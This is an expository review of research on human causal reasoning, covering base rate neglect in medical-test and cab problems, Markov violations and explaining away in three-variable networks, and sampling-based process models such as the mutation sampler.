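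Hayes, Newell and Hawkins (2013), in *Causal model and sampling approaches to reducing base rate neglect*, gave the 5.1% problem to 100 Australian undergraduates. Half read the cyst version. Half of each group could also press a button to draw women at random from those who had tested positive and see whether each had cancer. Most drew so few samples that they saw at most one case of cancer. The cyst version reduced the share of answers at 65% or above from 44% to 24%, and sampling had an effect of the same size. Yet only 12% of all participants answered between 4% and 6%, and neither change raised that figure. Both changes helped people pick 5% from a list of four options, so some may have had a rough idea of the answer without being able to calculate it.

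The benefit of sampling is weak evidence that people had begun to take the base rate into account. Every woman in the samples had already tested positive, so the share who had cancer was an estimate of the answer, and participants could report it without combining it with anything else. Another 50 students who only read the totals from earlier participants' samples did about as well, so participants didn't need to draw the samples themselves.

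In *Causal explanation improves judgment under uncertainty, but rarely in a Bayesian way*, Hayes, Ngo and colleagues (2018) again found that naming a cause made errors smaller without making correct answers more common. They also found that some people paid more attention to whichever number now had an explanation, while others approximated one part of Bayes' rule. Few of the improvements came from the full calculation that Krynski's third step requires.

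### When the causal formula and Bayes' rule disagree

For the cyst version, Krynski calculates the probability of cancer as

P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) / [P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) + P(cyst) × P(positive | cyst)].

The ordinary form of Bayes' rule has P(no cancer) × P(positive | no cancer) in place of the last product. McNair and Feeney point out that the two formulas agree only when the disease is rare. In the second experiment, the product for cysts is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the corresponding product in Bayes' rule is 0.99 × 0.15, or 0.1485. The answer is about 5.1% either way. But if the prevalence is 20%, with the other figures unchanged, the causal formula gives

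0.16 / (0.16 + 0.15) ≈ 0.52,

and Bayes' rule gives

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.8 × 0.15) ≈ 0.57.

The gap comes from different assumptions about which women the 15% refers to. In the causal formula, it is a share of all women, and no one in that 15% has cancer. In Bayes' rule, it is a share of the women without cancer. A third possibility is that 15% of all women, with or without cancer, have a cyst that would produce a positive result, and that the cyst and the cancer combine as causes by noisy-OR. The table shows the results for 1,000 women, of whom 200 have cancer.

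| What the 15% describes | Positive, with cancer | Positive, without cancer | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer | 160 | 120 | 0.57 |
| All women, but cysts never occur with cancer | 160 | 150 | 0.52 |
| All women, with cysts independent of cancer | 166 | 120 | 0.58 |

If cysts are independent of cancer, 30 of the 150 women with such a cyst also have cancer. The causal formula wrongly counts those 30 as false positives. It also misses 6 women with cancer who test positive only because of a cyst. At a prevalence of 1%, so few women have both conditions that these errors hardly matter.

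A causal Bayesian network obeys the ordinary laws of probability, although McNair and Feeney describe the two formulas as different standards of correct reasoning. Bayes' rule gives the right answer in every row of the table once the false-positive rate fits the story, and the causal model adds a way to decide what the numbers mean. In the second row, for example, 150 of the 800 women without cancer test positive, so the false-positive rate is 18.75% and Bayes' rule also gives 0.52.

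McNair and Feeney may have marked a few correct answers wrong in their third experiment. Their three-number version said that 15% "of those without cancer" tested positive because of a cyst, so the ordinary form of Bayes' rule was appropriate, but they scored this version and others like it with the causal formula. The two formulas gave answers that differed by up to 6 percentage points.

### Cabs, spies and second mammograms

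In another well-known problem, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% blue. A witness who identifies colors correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.12/0.29, or 41%, but most people say 80%. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1980 that the median answer fell to 60% when people were told instead that 85% of the city's cab accidents involved green cabs and 15% involved blue ones. They argued that people use a base rate more readily when it suggests a cause, such as reckless drivers at the green company.

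Krynski revised the problem to give a cause for the witness's errors. In the new version, faded paint made 20% of each company's cabs look like the other's. Among MIT students, 11 of 24 solved this version and 2 of 23 solved the original. Tversky and Kahneman's theory doesn't explain this improvement, because the base rate was the same in both versions.

Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, tested Tversky and Kahneman's two versions on 337 people online and found no difference between them, with a median answer of 75% in both. Sloman also asked each person which facts in the story affected which others. Median answers were between 46% and 68% among people who said that both the base rate and the witness's accuracy mattered, while those who left out the base rate gave answers around 80%. But one question asked whether a change in the percentage of blue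 cabs would change the person's belief about the cab in the story. That is close to asking whether they would use the base rate, so the match with their answers is weak evidence that people reasoned causally.

Another of Krynski's experiments required no arithmetic. In it, 152 MIT students read about a CIA team whose members were mostly women and mostly short. Some read that recruiters had wanted women, and others that recruiters had wanted short people. The students then judged whether the men on the team would be shorter than average. If recruiters chose by sex, the network is height←sex→team, and a man's membership is no evidence about his height. If they chose by height, the network is sex→height→team, and the men should be shorter than average. The most common answer was correct in both cases, and also when students inferred sex from height. People can therefore use causal structure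 to judge correctly whether a base rate matters.

A similar test adds a second positive mammogram to Krynski's first problem. If false positives are random errors, only 0.36% of healthy women (6% of 6%) will get two, and the probability of cancer rises from 25% to 85%. But if cysts cause the false positives, a cyst that caused the first will also cause the second, so the probability stays at 25%. The figures for a single mammogram are the same in both cases. Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues (2014), in *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty*, found in two experiments that a second positive result raised people's estimates less when they knew of a cause for the false positives. This is good evidence that people include the cause in their reasoning, even if they can't calculate the right answer from it.

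### Natural frequencies and nested sets

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage blame the way the problem presents its numbers. They recommend natural frequencies, which are counts like those a doctor would accumulate by seeing patients. For example, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and 95 of the other 990 also test positive. The counts already reflect the rarity of cancer, so the reader only has to divide 8 by the 103 women who test positive. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) describe a study in which 8% of physicians came close to the right answer when given probabilities and 46% when given frequencies.

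Gigerenzer and Hoffrage originally proposed that counts help because human minds evolved to handle them rather than probabilities. Supporters of the nested-set account think counts help because they show which groups contain which others. For example, counts make it clear that the 8 women with cancer and a positive test are among the 103 who test positive. On this view, a diagram or a clearer sentence should help too. The review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* finds general agreement that making these sets clear improves people's answers, whatever the reason.

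Krynski accepts that frequencies help but attributes this to simpler arithmetic. Both versions of the cyst problem used percentages, so the format alone can't explain the difference between them. The nested-set account is a more plausible explanation. In the second experiment, the cyst version describes both cancer and cysts as shares of all the women, so the reader can compare 0.8% with 15% directly. In the standard version, the reader first has to work out how many women don't have cancer. McNair and Feeney's three-number version lacks this advantage but produced almost as many correct answers, which suggests that the cause itself also helps.

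Naming a cause and using natural frequencies may partly substitute for each other. Hayes and colleagues found in 2018 that naming a cause reduced errors most when the numbers were percentages, but in McNair and Feeney's second experiment it still increased correct answers to problems that already used natural frequencies. For a doctor who wants patients to understand one test result, the evidence for frequencies is stronger. Frequencies are less useful for deciding whether to repeat the test, because counts from one round of screening don't show whether the same healthy women would test positive again.

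*Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases* (2023) reports that untrained people overestimated the probability of cancer when judging the output of a computer program that looks for it. They gave the base rate too little weight and, at some base rates, also neglected the false-alarm rate, but only the combined effect of all the errors was statistically significant.

Konuk, Navarre and Mascarenhas (2024), in *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning*, tested Krynski and Tenenbaum's account against the idea that people report how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis instead of how probable the hypothesis is. A positive mammogram is strong evidence for cancer because it raises the probability nearly eightfold, but cancer remains unlikely. Their experiment separated the two influences and found evidence for both, with the clarity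 of the causal story affecting how much people relied on the strength of the evidence. Naming a cause may therefore help some people notice that they are being asked for a probability, as well as helping them fit the false-positive rate into the causal story.

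## Testing people's inferences on three-variable networks

People may get the mammogram problem wrong only because they have trouble with percentages. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by showing people a small causal system one case at a time, then asking what they expect in new cases. This is a more direct test because the researchers know both the diagram and the evidence each person has seen. Rottman and Hastie ran such a test on a chain, a common cause and a common effect in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* (2015), and published a longer article on the work in 2016.

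### Learning from 32 cases

Rottman and Hastie had 51 students at the University of Chicago pretend to be physiologists. In one of three stories, the students studied how the body absorbs water, protein and fructose. Absorption of each could be high or low. The students first saw a diagram with arrows between the variables, then the measurements of 32 healthy people, one person at a time. They then answered questions such as how many of 20 new people with high fructose absorption would also have high water absorption. Rottman and Hastie paid 8 cents for each correct answer. They told the students to ignore anything they knew about physiology and to assume that no other variables mattered.

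The table shows how many people had each combination of measurements.

| Y and Z | Chain or common cause, X high | Chain or common cause, X low | Common effect, X high | Common effect, X low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Y high, Z low | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Y low, Z high | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Both low | 3 | 9 | 4 | 8 |

The chain X→Y→Z and the common cause X←Y→Z share their columns because the same data fit both, as with smoking and yellow teeth. Of the 12 people with high Y and high Z, 9 had high X, so someone who knows that a person has high Y and high Z should have a credence of 0.75 in high X. Her credence should be the same if Z is low, since 3 of the 4 people with high Y and low Z had high X. Once she knows Y, Z should make no difference, but Z is informative if she doesn't know Y, since 10 of the 16 people with high Z had high X, compared with 6 of the 16 with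 low Z.

In the common effect X→Y←Z, each cause is high half the time and has a strength of 0.5 under noisy-OR. Of the 14 people with high Y, 10 (0.71) had high X. Ten of those 14 also had high Z, and 6 of these 10 (0.60) had high X. The other 4 had low Z, and all of them had high X, because Y was high only when at least one cause was. With explaining away, the credence that X is high, given high Y, should therefore be 1 when Z is low and 0.60 when Z is high.

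| Structure | What the student knows | Correct credence in high X | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Y high, Z high | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Chain | Y high, Z low | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Common cause | Y high, Z high | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Common cause | Y high, Z low | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Common effect | Y high, Z high | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Common effect | Y high, Z unknown | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Common effect | Y high, Z low | 1 | 0.69 |

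Psychologists call the gaps in the first two structures Markov violations, meaning judgments that treat two variables as related when the network implies they are independent. The gap of 0.19 in the chain is large, since even for someone who doesn't know Y, news about Z should change the credence in X by only 0.25.

The violations were common. Of the 51 students, 44 gave higher answers on average when the irrelevant variable was high. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of them, even though each student had made only 12 relevant judgments. Chance alone would have produced one or two such cases. None of the other 7 students gave significantly lower answers when the irrelevant variable was high.

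Some of the students' gap in the chain could be reasonable caution, since only four people had high Y and low Z. A learner who considers each combination separately and begins by treating every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely would answer 0.71 when Z is high and 0.67 when it is low. That gap of about 0.05 is a quarter of the students' gap. The same learner would still explain away, answering 0.58 when Z is high and 0.83 when it is low, whereas the students' answers hardly differed.

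Offering the students more than 8 cents probably would not have improved their answers much either. Ambuehl and colleagues report that biases in other judgment tasks shrink only slightly, if at all, when experimenters raise the stakes by orders of magnitude.

### Too much weight on agreement

Derringer and Rottman (2018), in *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, suggest that people follow a principle of "cue consistency". Under this principle, people think an unknown variable is more likely to be high when more of the known variables are high. This fits the results for the chain and the common cause, where a low Z lowered people's answers. It also helps account for weak explaining away, since a high value for one cause raises people's answers for the other.

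Cue consistency can't be the whole explanation. It implies that the answer for the common effect should be lowest when Z is low, but the students gave 0.69 in that case and 0.59 when Z was unknown. They seem to have realized that if Z was low, something else must have raised Y.

People do explain away more when the correct amount is larger. But in the second experiment of the 2016 article, the answers for low and high Z should have differed by 0.67, and participants' answers differed by only 0.17. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) also reports that people usually explain away less than the causal structure requires.

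### Descriptions of causes compared with data

Before Rottman and Hastie, most researchers had only described the causes to their participants. In *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, Rehder (2014) ran five experiments in which adults learned about invented causal systems, such as economies where interest rates affect both trade deficits and retirement savings. The participants then chose which of two cases was more likely to have a given feature. They showed a small but persistent tendency to violate the Markov condition, and no reliable explaining away.

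These participants could not have relied on what they already knew about economics. Some learned that low interest rates cause high retirement savings and others that high interest rates do, so any belief they already held about the link would have helped one group and misled the other. But a description alone leaves out how strong the causes are, and it may also leave out how they combine. So weak explaining away is easier to justify in such experiments than in Rottman and Hastie's, where the students could get the correct answers directly from the cases they had seen.

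About a quarter of the people in Rehder's experiments made about 60% of the errors. This seems to conflict with the finding about 44 of the 51 students in Chicago, but both results could hold if most people lean slightly toward agreement and a minority lean heavily.

In *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017), Rehder and Waldmann compared people who were given a description of the causal relations, data from which to learn them, or both. According to Derringer and Rottman, judgments were most accurate when people had only the data. Two of the conditions had average Markov violations of 0.06 and 0.15, and explaining away was about 0.15 and 0.25 when the correct amount was 0.46. One reading is that a causal story encourages people to expect everything in it to occur together.

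Derringer and Rottman's own experiment shows that people make the error even without a story. They recruited 230 people online to learn about microbes, whose features included long or short cilia and a round or oval nucleus, without telling them whether or how the features were related. Participants predicted features of 55 to 58 microbes, with feedback each time and small bonuses for accuracy. When the data matched a chain or common cause, the correct answer with agreeing evidence was 0.83, and people gave 0.75 on average. With conflicting evidence, the correct answer was 0.80, and they gave 0.52. When the data matched a common effect, the correct answer with agreeing evidence was 0.47, and people gave 0.53. With conflicting evidence, it was 0.82, and they gave 0.62.

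Because the program decided at random which shapes and colors went together, people had to learn the correlations before they could overextend them. This also rules out the idea that they merely matched one "high" with another. The experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that descriptions cause most of the error, since the 0.23 gap in the first pair of answers is larger than either gap from 2017. The tasks differed in many other ways, though.

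### What people get right

People in these experiments usually revise their credences in the right direction, but their answers typically stay too close to 0.5, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. After learning about the microbes, participants thought an effect was more likely when its cause was present, but their average answer was 0.70 when the correct answer was 0.83.

Rottman and Hastie's students also did well at treating two causes as independent when they knew nothing about the causes' common effect. Their credence in one cause was 0.52 when the other was high and 0.51 when it was low, and the correct answer was 0.50 both times. A person who expected all the variables in a diagram to go together would have given a clearly higher answer when the other cause was high.

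Other studies show that people distinguish causes from effects. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) reviews evidence that people's inferences depend on which way the arrow points, and that people know an intervention on a variable changes its effects but not its causes. Ambuehl and colleagues report that learning the middle variable of a chain weakens people's inferences from one end to the other. The Markov condition requires those inferences to disappear, so people adjust in the right direction but not far enough.

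The direction of reasoning affects which mistakes people make. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* (Fernbach and Rehder, 2013) describes earlier studies by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman in which people overlooked other causes when reasoning from a cause to its effect, but took account of them about as well as they should when reasoning from an effect to its cause. Suppose a cause produces its effect 40% of the time, and other causes produce it 75% of the time. When the cause is present, the effect has a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.85, but someone who considers only that cause will say 0.40.

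This neglect can make evidence for an outcome lower people's confidence in it. Before the 2010 American elections, some people read that a newspaper had endorsed a single Republican candidate. They were less willing to bet that the Republicans would win the House of Representatives than people who had read nothing, apparently because the weak endorsement kept them from considering better reasons to expect a win. In one of Fernbach and Rehder's own experiments, people came close to the correct answers when the question stated whether the other causes were present or absent.

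### A richer network than the one in the instructions

Participants may reason correctly about a network that differs from the one in the instructions. For example, a boiler might heat two radiators through one pump. When the boiler is on, the pump works 80% of the time, and when the pump works, each radiator has a 0.9 probability of getting warm. A radiator is therefore warm with probability 0.72. But if the other radiator is warm, the pump must be working, and the probability is 0.90. If the other radiator is cold, the pump may have failed, and the probability is about 0.26. Someone whose diagram shows only a boiler and two radiators would call these inferences a Markov violation, although they are correct. If each radiator had a separate pump, the probability would be 0.72 whether the other radiator was warm or cold.

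Park and Sloman (2013), in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning*, tested this idea in three experiments with common causes and chains, varying whether the links in a network worked through the same mechanism or different ones. Some participants read a description of the mechanisms, while others had to infer them, for example from whether the lines joining a machine's parts were the same color. People violated the Markov condition more often when the mechanisms were the same, as they should if they were thinking of a hidden variable like the pump. In the third experiment, some pairs of judgments differed by about 0.2 and others by no more than 0.01. Johnson and Ahn, reviewing research on mechanisms, also conclude that knowledge of how a cause works can override the Markov condition.

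A related question is whether the cause or the effect is responsible when a cause fails to produce its effect. If one of two listeners misses a speaker's words, the speaker may be mumbling, in which case the other listener will probably miss them too. But if the first listener wasn't paying attention, the second may hear perfectly well. In *Agents and Causes*, Mayrhofer and Waldmann used a model of such failures to predict that Markov violations should depend on which variable people regard as the active one, and their experiments confirmed this. The result is good evidence that beliefs about mechanisms affect people's answers, because they derived the prediction from the model instead of explaining the result afterwards.

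People might also construct extra links as they think. In early experiments reported in *Human Deviations from Normative Causal Reasoning*, Rehder (2006) asked one group to answer within 14 seconds and another to justify each choice aloud. The group that gave justifications made more errors. Rehder suggested that these people had more time to imagine further connections, such as a way for small trade deficits to affect retirement savings directly. The 2014 study gives this explanation less support, since deadlines neither increased nor reduced errors. Still, the errors don't seem to be slips that careful thought would remove.

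Another version of the defense is that "high" is ambiguous, since it could mean barely above average or far above it. If Y is high and Z is low, a sensible person may guess that Y is only just high, which makes a high X less likely. To remove the ambiguity, Rottman and Hastie gave another 50 students exact values from 0 to 100. Z still had a statistically reliable influence on estimates of X in the common-cause network, but no longer in the chain. Students also explained away, but too weakly. When Y stayed the same, each extra point on one cause should have lowered the estimate of the other by 0.8 points, but the average reduction was probably between 0.14 and 0.42.

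With exact values, the students also made an error that had not appeared with high and low values. When they didn't know the value of the effect, their estimates of one cause rose with the value of the other cause, although the two were unrelated in the data. Ambiguous measurement therefore explains at most some of the violations.

Rottman and Hastie's first experiment is also a problem for the hidden-cause defense in general. Even if a student imagined a hidden variable behind water, protein and fructose absorption, despite the instruction not to, a network that reproduces the counts in the table would still give 0.75 for both questions about the chain, because those answers depend only on the counts. The defense works here only if her beliefs about mechanisms outweighed the 32 cases or she remembered the cases poorly.

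### Doubt about the diagram

A person can also violate the Markov condition correctly if she isn't sure that the diagram is right. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*, propose that people divide their credence between two hypotheses. According to H, the experimenter's network is correct. According to H\*, the variables have nothing to do with one another, and all eight combinations of high and low are equally likely. The credence in any combination is then

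P(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z | H) × P(H) + P(X, Y, Z | H\*) × P(H\*).

Marchant and colleagues fitted this model to answers that Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues had collected for *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*. The best fit had a credence of 0.59 in the experimenter's network. That experiment taught people the same probabilities as Rottman and Hastie's, so the calculation for the chain is easy to follow:

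1. Suppose Y and Z are both high. This has a probability of 0.375 if the chain is correct and 0.25 if the variables are unrelated, so the credence in the chain rises from 0.59 to 0.68.
2. X is high with probability 0.75 on the chain and 0.5 otherwise. The average, weighted by the new credences, is 0.67.
3. If Y is high and Z is low, the probabilities are 0.125 and 0.25. The credence in the chain falls to 0.42, and the credence in a high X is only 0.60.

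Z matters here because it is evidence about whether the diagram can be trusted. The following table applies the same 0.59 to five of Rottman and Hastie's questions.

| Structure and evidence | Taught network | Uncertain reasoner | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: Y high, Z high | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Chain: Y high, Z low | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Common effect: Y high, Z high | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
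| Common effect: Y high, Z unknown | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Common effect: Y high, Z low | 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Uncertainty accounts well for three of the five answers. It fails when all the evidence agrees, because the students' credences were then higher than the model allows. In the chain, the model averages 0.75 with 0.5, so it cannot give more than 0.75.

Across the 81 questions in Kolvoort and colleagues' data, the model's typical error was 5.2 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for a reasoner who trusts the diagram completely. It also did better for 40 of the 43 participants. To check that this wasn't just from fitting an extra number, Marchant and colleagues set the credence using two of the structures and predicted the answers for the third, with almost no loss of accuracy. But some of the success comes from conservatism, since pulling answers toward 0.5 will make any model fit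 people better. Also, when participants knew an effect had occurred, they thought one cause more likely if the other was present, while the model predicts the opposite.

A credence of 0.59 is surprisingly low for someone who has seen the data. The 32 cases in the table are about 4,300 times as probable if the chain is correct as they are if the variables are unrelated. A person who conditionalized on them and ended with a credence of 0.59 must have started with a credence of about 1 in 3,000 in the diagram she had just seen. Marchant and colleagues reply that people may doubt whether the diagram applies to the case in the question, and that inattentive answers may have lowered the estimate. The first reply would be stronger if the cases had included some people in whom the variables seemed unrelated, but the counts match the chain exactly.

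A further difficulty comes from Rehder's 2025 experiment, in which 112 students at New York University read about a variable X that causes both A and B, each of which affects Z. For someone who knows X and has no information about Z, A and B should be independent. When every cause made its effect more likely, the students' answers violated this independence by an average of 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. When the description said that A or B made Z less likely, the violation shrank to 2.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

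Neither defense, in its simple form, predicts this result. Changing an arrow into Z gives people no reason to place more trust in the arrows from X to A and B, or to stop suspecting that a shared mechanism lies behind them. Rehder predicted the result from a theory that people reason from a small number of mental samples.

### How the defense could fail

A theorist who adds hidden causes after seeing people's answers can fit any credences that obey the laws of probability. Philosophers have had a similar argument about causation itself. Nancy Cartwright described a factory process that produces a useful chemical 80% of the time and a pollutant on exactly the same occasions. Someone who knows that the process ran can still learn from the pollutant that the chemical is there. Defenders of the Markov condition, such as Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, answer that a fuller description of the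 process would restore independence. If theorists can always defend people's judgments in the same way, no Markov violation will count as an error.

Psychologists can avoid this by specifying the richer network in advance, as Park and Sloman did when they manipulated the mechanisms. They could also ask people beforehand what else they think connects the variables, then check whether those who name a shared mechanism commit more violations. If the proposal about uncertainty is right, violations should shrink as people see more cases that fit the diagram. Violations should also be larger among people who readily take evidence about the strength of one link as evidence about another. Marchant and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence for this second prediction.

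The laws of probability provide a test that works for any network. A person's credence in X given only Y is a weighted average of her credence given Y and a high Z and her credence given Y and a low Z, so it must lie between them. For the common effect, Rottman and Hastie's students gave average answers of 0.70 and 0.69 when they knew Z, and 0.59 when they didn't. No network or mixture of networks can yield these three numbers, whatever hidden causes are included.

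The averages may still be misleading, and each student may have been coherent. Half the students might have thought that a high Z made X much more likely, and the other half much less likely, while each half expected Z to be in the state they thought made X less likely. That would be an odd coincidence, since all of them had seen the same 14 people with high Y, 10 of whom had high Z. To settle this, researchers would need to compare each student's three answers, and preferably repeat every question to separate incoherence from careless responses.

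## Reasoning from a few mental samples

Hidden mechanisms or doubts about the diagram would justify people's answers because people would be reasoning from a different network. People might instead have the right network but take a shortcut in calculating from it. The psychologists Zachary Davis and Bob Rehder proposed such a shortcut, the mutation sampler, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2020). In their account, people imagine a few concrete cases, such as an economy with low interest rates and high retirement savings, and judge how likely something is by how often it occurs in those cases. This is a rational process model because the answers would approach the network's exact answers if people imagined enough cases.

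### A random walk over possible cases

The mutation sampler picks its cases by Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities that would take too long to calculate. Three yes-or-no variables have eight possible combinations of values, or states. The method takes a random walk among them, repeating three steps:

1. Pick one variable at random and consider the state that differs from the current one only in that variable.
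2. If the new state is at least as probable as the current one, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so a state that is a third as probable wins a third of the time.
3. Count the state the walk is now in, even if it has not moved.

Over a long walk, the share of counts in each state approaches that state's true probability. To see why, suppose state A is three times as probable as its neighbor B. Every proposed move from B to A is accepted, but only a third of those from A to B are. Once the walk has spent three times as long in A as in B, the moves in the two directions balance and the shares stop changing. Each step uses only the ratio of two neighbors' probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. That ratio is easy to calculate because most factors in the network's formula are the same for both states and cancel.

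Davis and Rehder also assume that a person's walk is short, about a dozen samples rather than thousands, and that it begins at a "prototype", a state that fits every arrow in the diagram. If every cause makes its effects more likely, the two prototypes are the states with everything present and with everything absent. A person can spot these without considering how strong the arrows are or even which way they point.

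Starting at a prototype is slightly better than starting at random. Davis and Rehder simulated walks of eight samples on 360,000 random five-variable networks, and the prototype start was more accurate about 55% of the time. The advantage appeared mostly in networks with many strong links.

### Eight states of a common cause

Rottman and Hastie's common cause X←Y→Z shows how a short walk goes wrong. The 32 cases they showed their students give the eight states these probabilities:

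- all three variables high, or all three low: 9/32 each
- one effect differs from Y (four states): 3/32 each
- both effects differ from Y (two states): 1/32 each

Suppose a walk begins with X, Y and Z all high. Changing X or Z leads to a state a third as probable, and changing Y leads to one a ninth as probable. At each step from the starting state, the walk therefore has about a 74% chance of staying there. If it leaves, it can easily come back, because a proposed move to the starting state always goes ahead. The table shows the average result of many walks, half starting with all three variables high and half with all three low.

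| | Exact | 32 samples | 8 samples | 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples in the two starting states | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| X high, given Y high and Z high | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| X high, given Y high and Z low | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each answer in the second row is the number of visits to the all-high state divided by the number of visits to all states with high Y and high Z. A short walk spends too long in the all-high state, so these answers are too high. The third row uses only states that are not starting points. A short walk visits all of them too rarely, but by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays correct. Z therefore seems to carry information about X even when Y is known, which is a Markov violation.

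With four samples, the gap is 0.12. Rottman and Hastie's students had the same gap, with average answers of 0.77 and 0.65. But both answers are about 0.10 lower than the walk's, so the walk reproduces the students' Markov violation but not their conservatism. When Davis and Rehder fit the model to data, they multiply its answers by an adjustable scaling factor, which can correct the overall level.

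### How well the model fits

Davis and Rehder fitted the sampler to 19 data sets from earlier experiments, in which 690 people had judged probabilities in eight kinds of network. They compared it with the exact network using AIC, a score that measures misfit and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower is better. The sampler scored better on all 19 data sets, and in 16 of them it was the better model for more of the participants. It also did better on 21 of 25 sets of judgments, from another 1,044 people, about whether an object belongs to a category. The sampler also accounted for people's mistake of treating the level of one substance in a patient's blood as weak evidence about another substance with the same cause, even when a doctor had set that level from outside.

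Davis and Rehder tested which assumptions matter by dropping them one at a time. For the probability judgments, the average AIC (lower is better) was 5,305 for the full model and 5,507 for the exact network. Letting the walk jump to any state, instead of changing one variable at a time, raised the score to 5,334. Letting it start anywhere raised it to 5,452. Most of the improvement over the exact network therefore depends on the starting point.

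This leaves room for a simpler explanation, in which people give too much weight to the all-present and all-absent states without taking a walk. Rehder (2016) had already proposed such a model in *Beyond Markov*, and Davis and Rehder report that a later version gives almost the same answers as short walks. *Beyond Markov* tested the model against the idea that information leaks through variables whose values are known, with less getting through each additional variable. In one condition, 48 students reasoned about a cause with two effects, each of which had an effect of its own. If information leaks, the two outermost variables should seem almost unrelated to someone who knows all three variables between them. The students' answers instead showed a relation of roughly 15 points on a 100-point scale, about as large as when they knew only the original cause. This counts against leaking but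 fits a walk and a simple bias equally well.

Davis and Rehder came closer to observing the samples. They gave 120 students 50 pennies each and asked them to spread the coins over the eight states in proportion to how often they expected each one. Students who had learned about a common effect put too many coins on the two prototypes, and the sampler fitted their coins much better than the exact network did (an AIC of 793 against 993, where lower is better). For a common cause, the exact network fitted better (805 against 914), although the coins still implied that the two effects were related once the cause was known. The experiment is good evidence that people's picture of the system is already distorted before they try to work out a conditional probability. It can't show whether they sample that picture afresh each time or have it stored.

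### When a cause prevents its effect

The sampler predicts that the Markov violation will change sign when a cause produces one effect and prevents another. Suppose low interest rates cause small trade deficits but prevent high retirement savings. Two states fit both arrows. One has low rates, small deficits and no high savings, and the other has high savings but neither low rates nor small deficits. A short walk from either state makes the two effects look negatively rather than positively related.

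Rehder and Davis (2021) tested this with 72 New York University students in *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links*. When both links were positive and the cause was present, students rated one effect at 72.5 out of 100 if the other was absent and 90 if it was present. When one link was preventive, they gave lower ratings if the other effect was present, as predicted. When both were preventive, they again gave higher ratings if the other effect was present, though the violation was smaller. The sampler had a better AIC than the exact network in all four versions, with the largest difference (103 against 120) when both links were positive. Rehder reports the same change of sign in later experiments with chains and common effects.

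The reversal is strong evidence against cue consistency, which predicts higher ratings when the other effect is present. It doesn't rule out Marchant and colleagues' model of a reasoner who doubts whether the diagram is right. If interest rates are low but savings are high, such a reasoner trusts the diagram less and so becomes less confident that the deficit is small.

Rehder's 2025 experiment separates the two explanations better. In it, X causes A and B, which both affect Z. If all four links are positive, the prototypes are the usual ones. But if A prevents Z while B causes it, no state fits all the links. When X is present, A and B should be present too, and then Z should be both absent and present. Davis and Rehder had suggested that people would then start from a random state. A walk with a random start doesn't favor states in which A and B agree, so the violations should disappear,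 whereas an uncertain reasoner should still commit them. In the experiment, the violations largely disappeared.

Rehder fitted the sampler with both kinds of start, as well as the exact network. The table gives the AIC scores.

| Links | Exact network | Sampler, prototype start | Sampler, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four positive | 170.0 | 166.0 | 168.0 |
| A prevents Z | 176.9 | 178.6 | 178.3 |
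| B prevents Z | 185.1 | 186.6 | 186.3 |

The exact network has the best score in the two lower rows. This is weaker evidence against the sampler than it looks, because a walk with a random start approximates the exact network but is penalized for one extra adjustable number. But the two kinds of start differ by only 0.3 points in those rows, so the fits hardly favor one over the other. The better evidence for the sampler is that Rehder used it to work out in advance where violations should vanish. Even that evidence is limited, because each preventive version had fewer than 30 students, and their answers were only about two and a half times as probable, or slightly more, if the violation was zero as if it was not.

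### Less time, same violations

If people reason by sampling, hurrying them should make their walks shorter and their violations larger. In the worked example, cutting the number of samples from eight to four widens the gap from 0.07 to 0.12. Deadlines made no difference in Rehder's 2014 study, but the task was complicated and the time limit may have been too generous.

*Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* tested the prediction more thoroughly. Forty-one people each answered 243 questions about three-variable networks, with 6, 9 or 20 seconds per question. The researchers excluded 15 people whose answers were too far off on average. Among the rest, the average error rose from 12.6 percentage points with 20 seconds to 14.5 with 6, and answers became more conservative, moving closer to 50%. Markov violations did not grow. The data were over 100 times as probable if the deadline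 had no effect on these violations as if it had one. Explaining away was no weaker under pressure. In a second experiment, Markov violations again appeared insensitive to time. People in that experiment had little confidence in their conservative answers, but the researchers found no such link between confidence and Markov violations. A shorter walk should make both conservatism and Markov violations worse, so these results suggest that the two have different causes.

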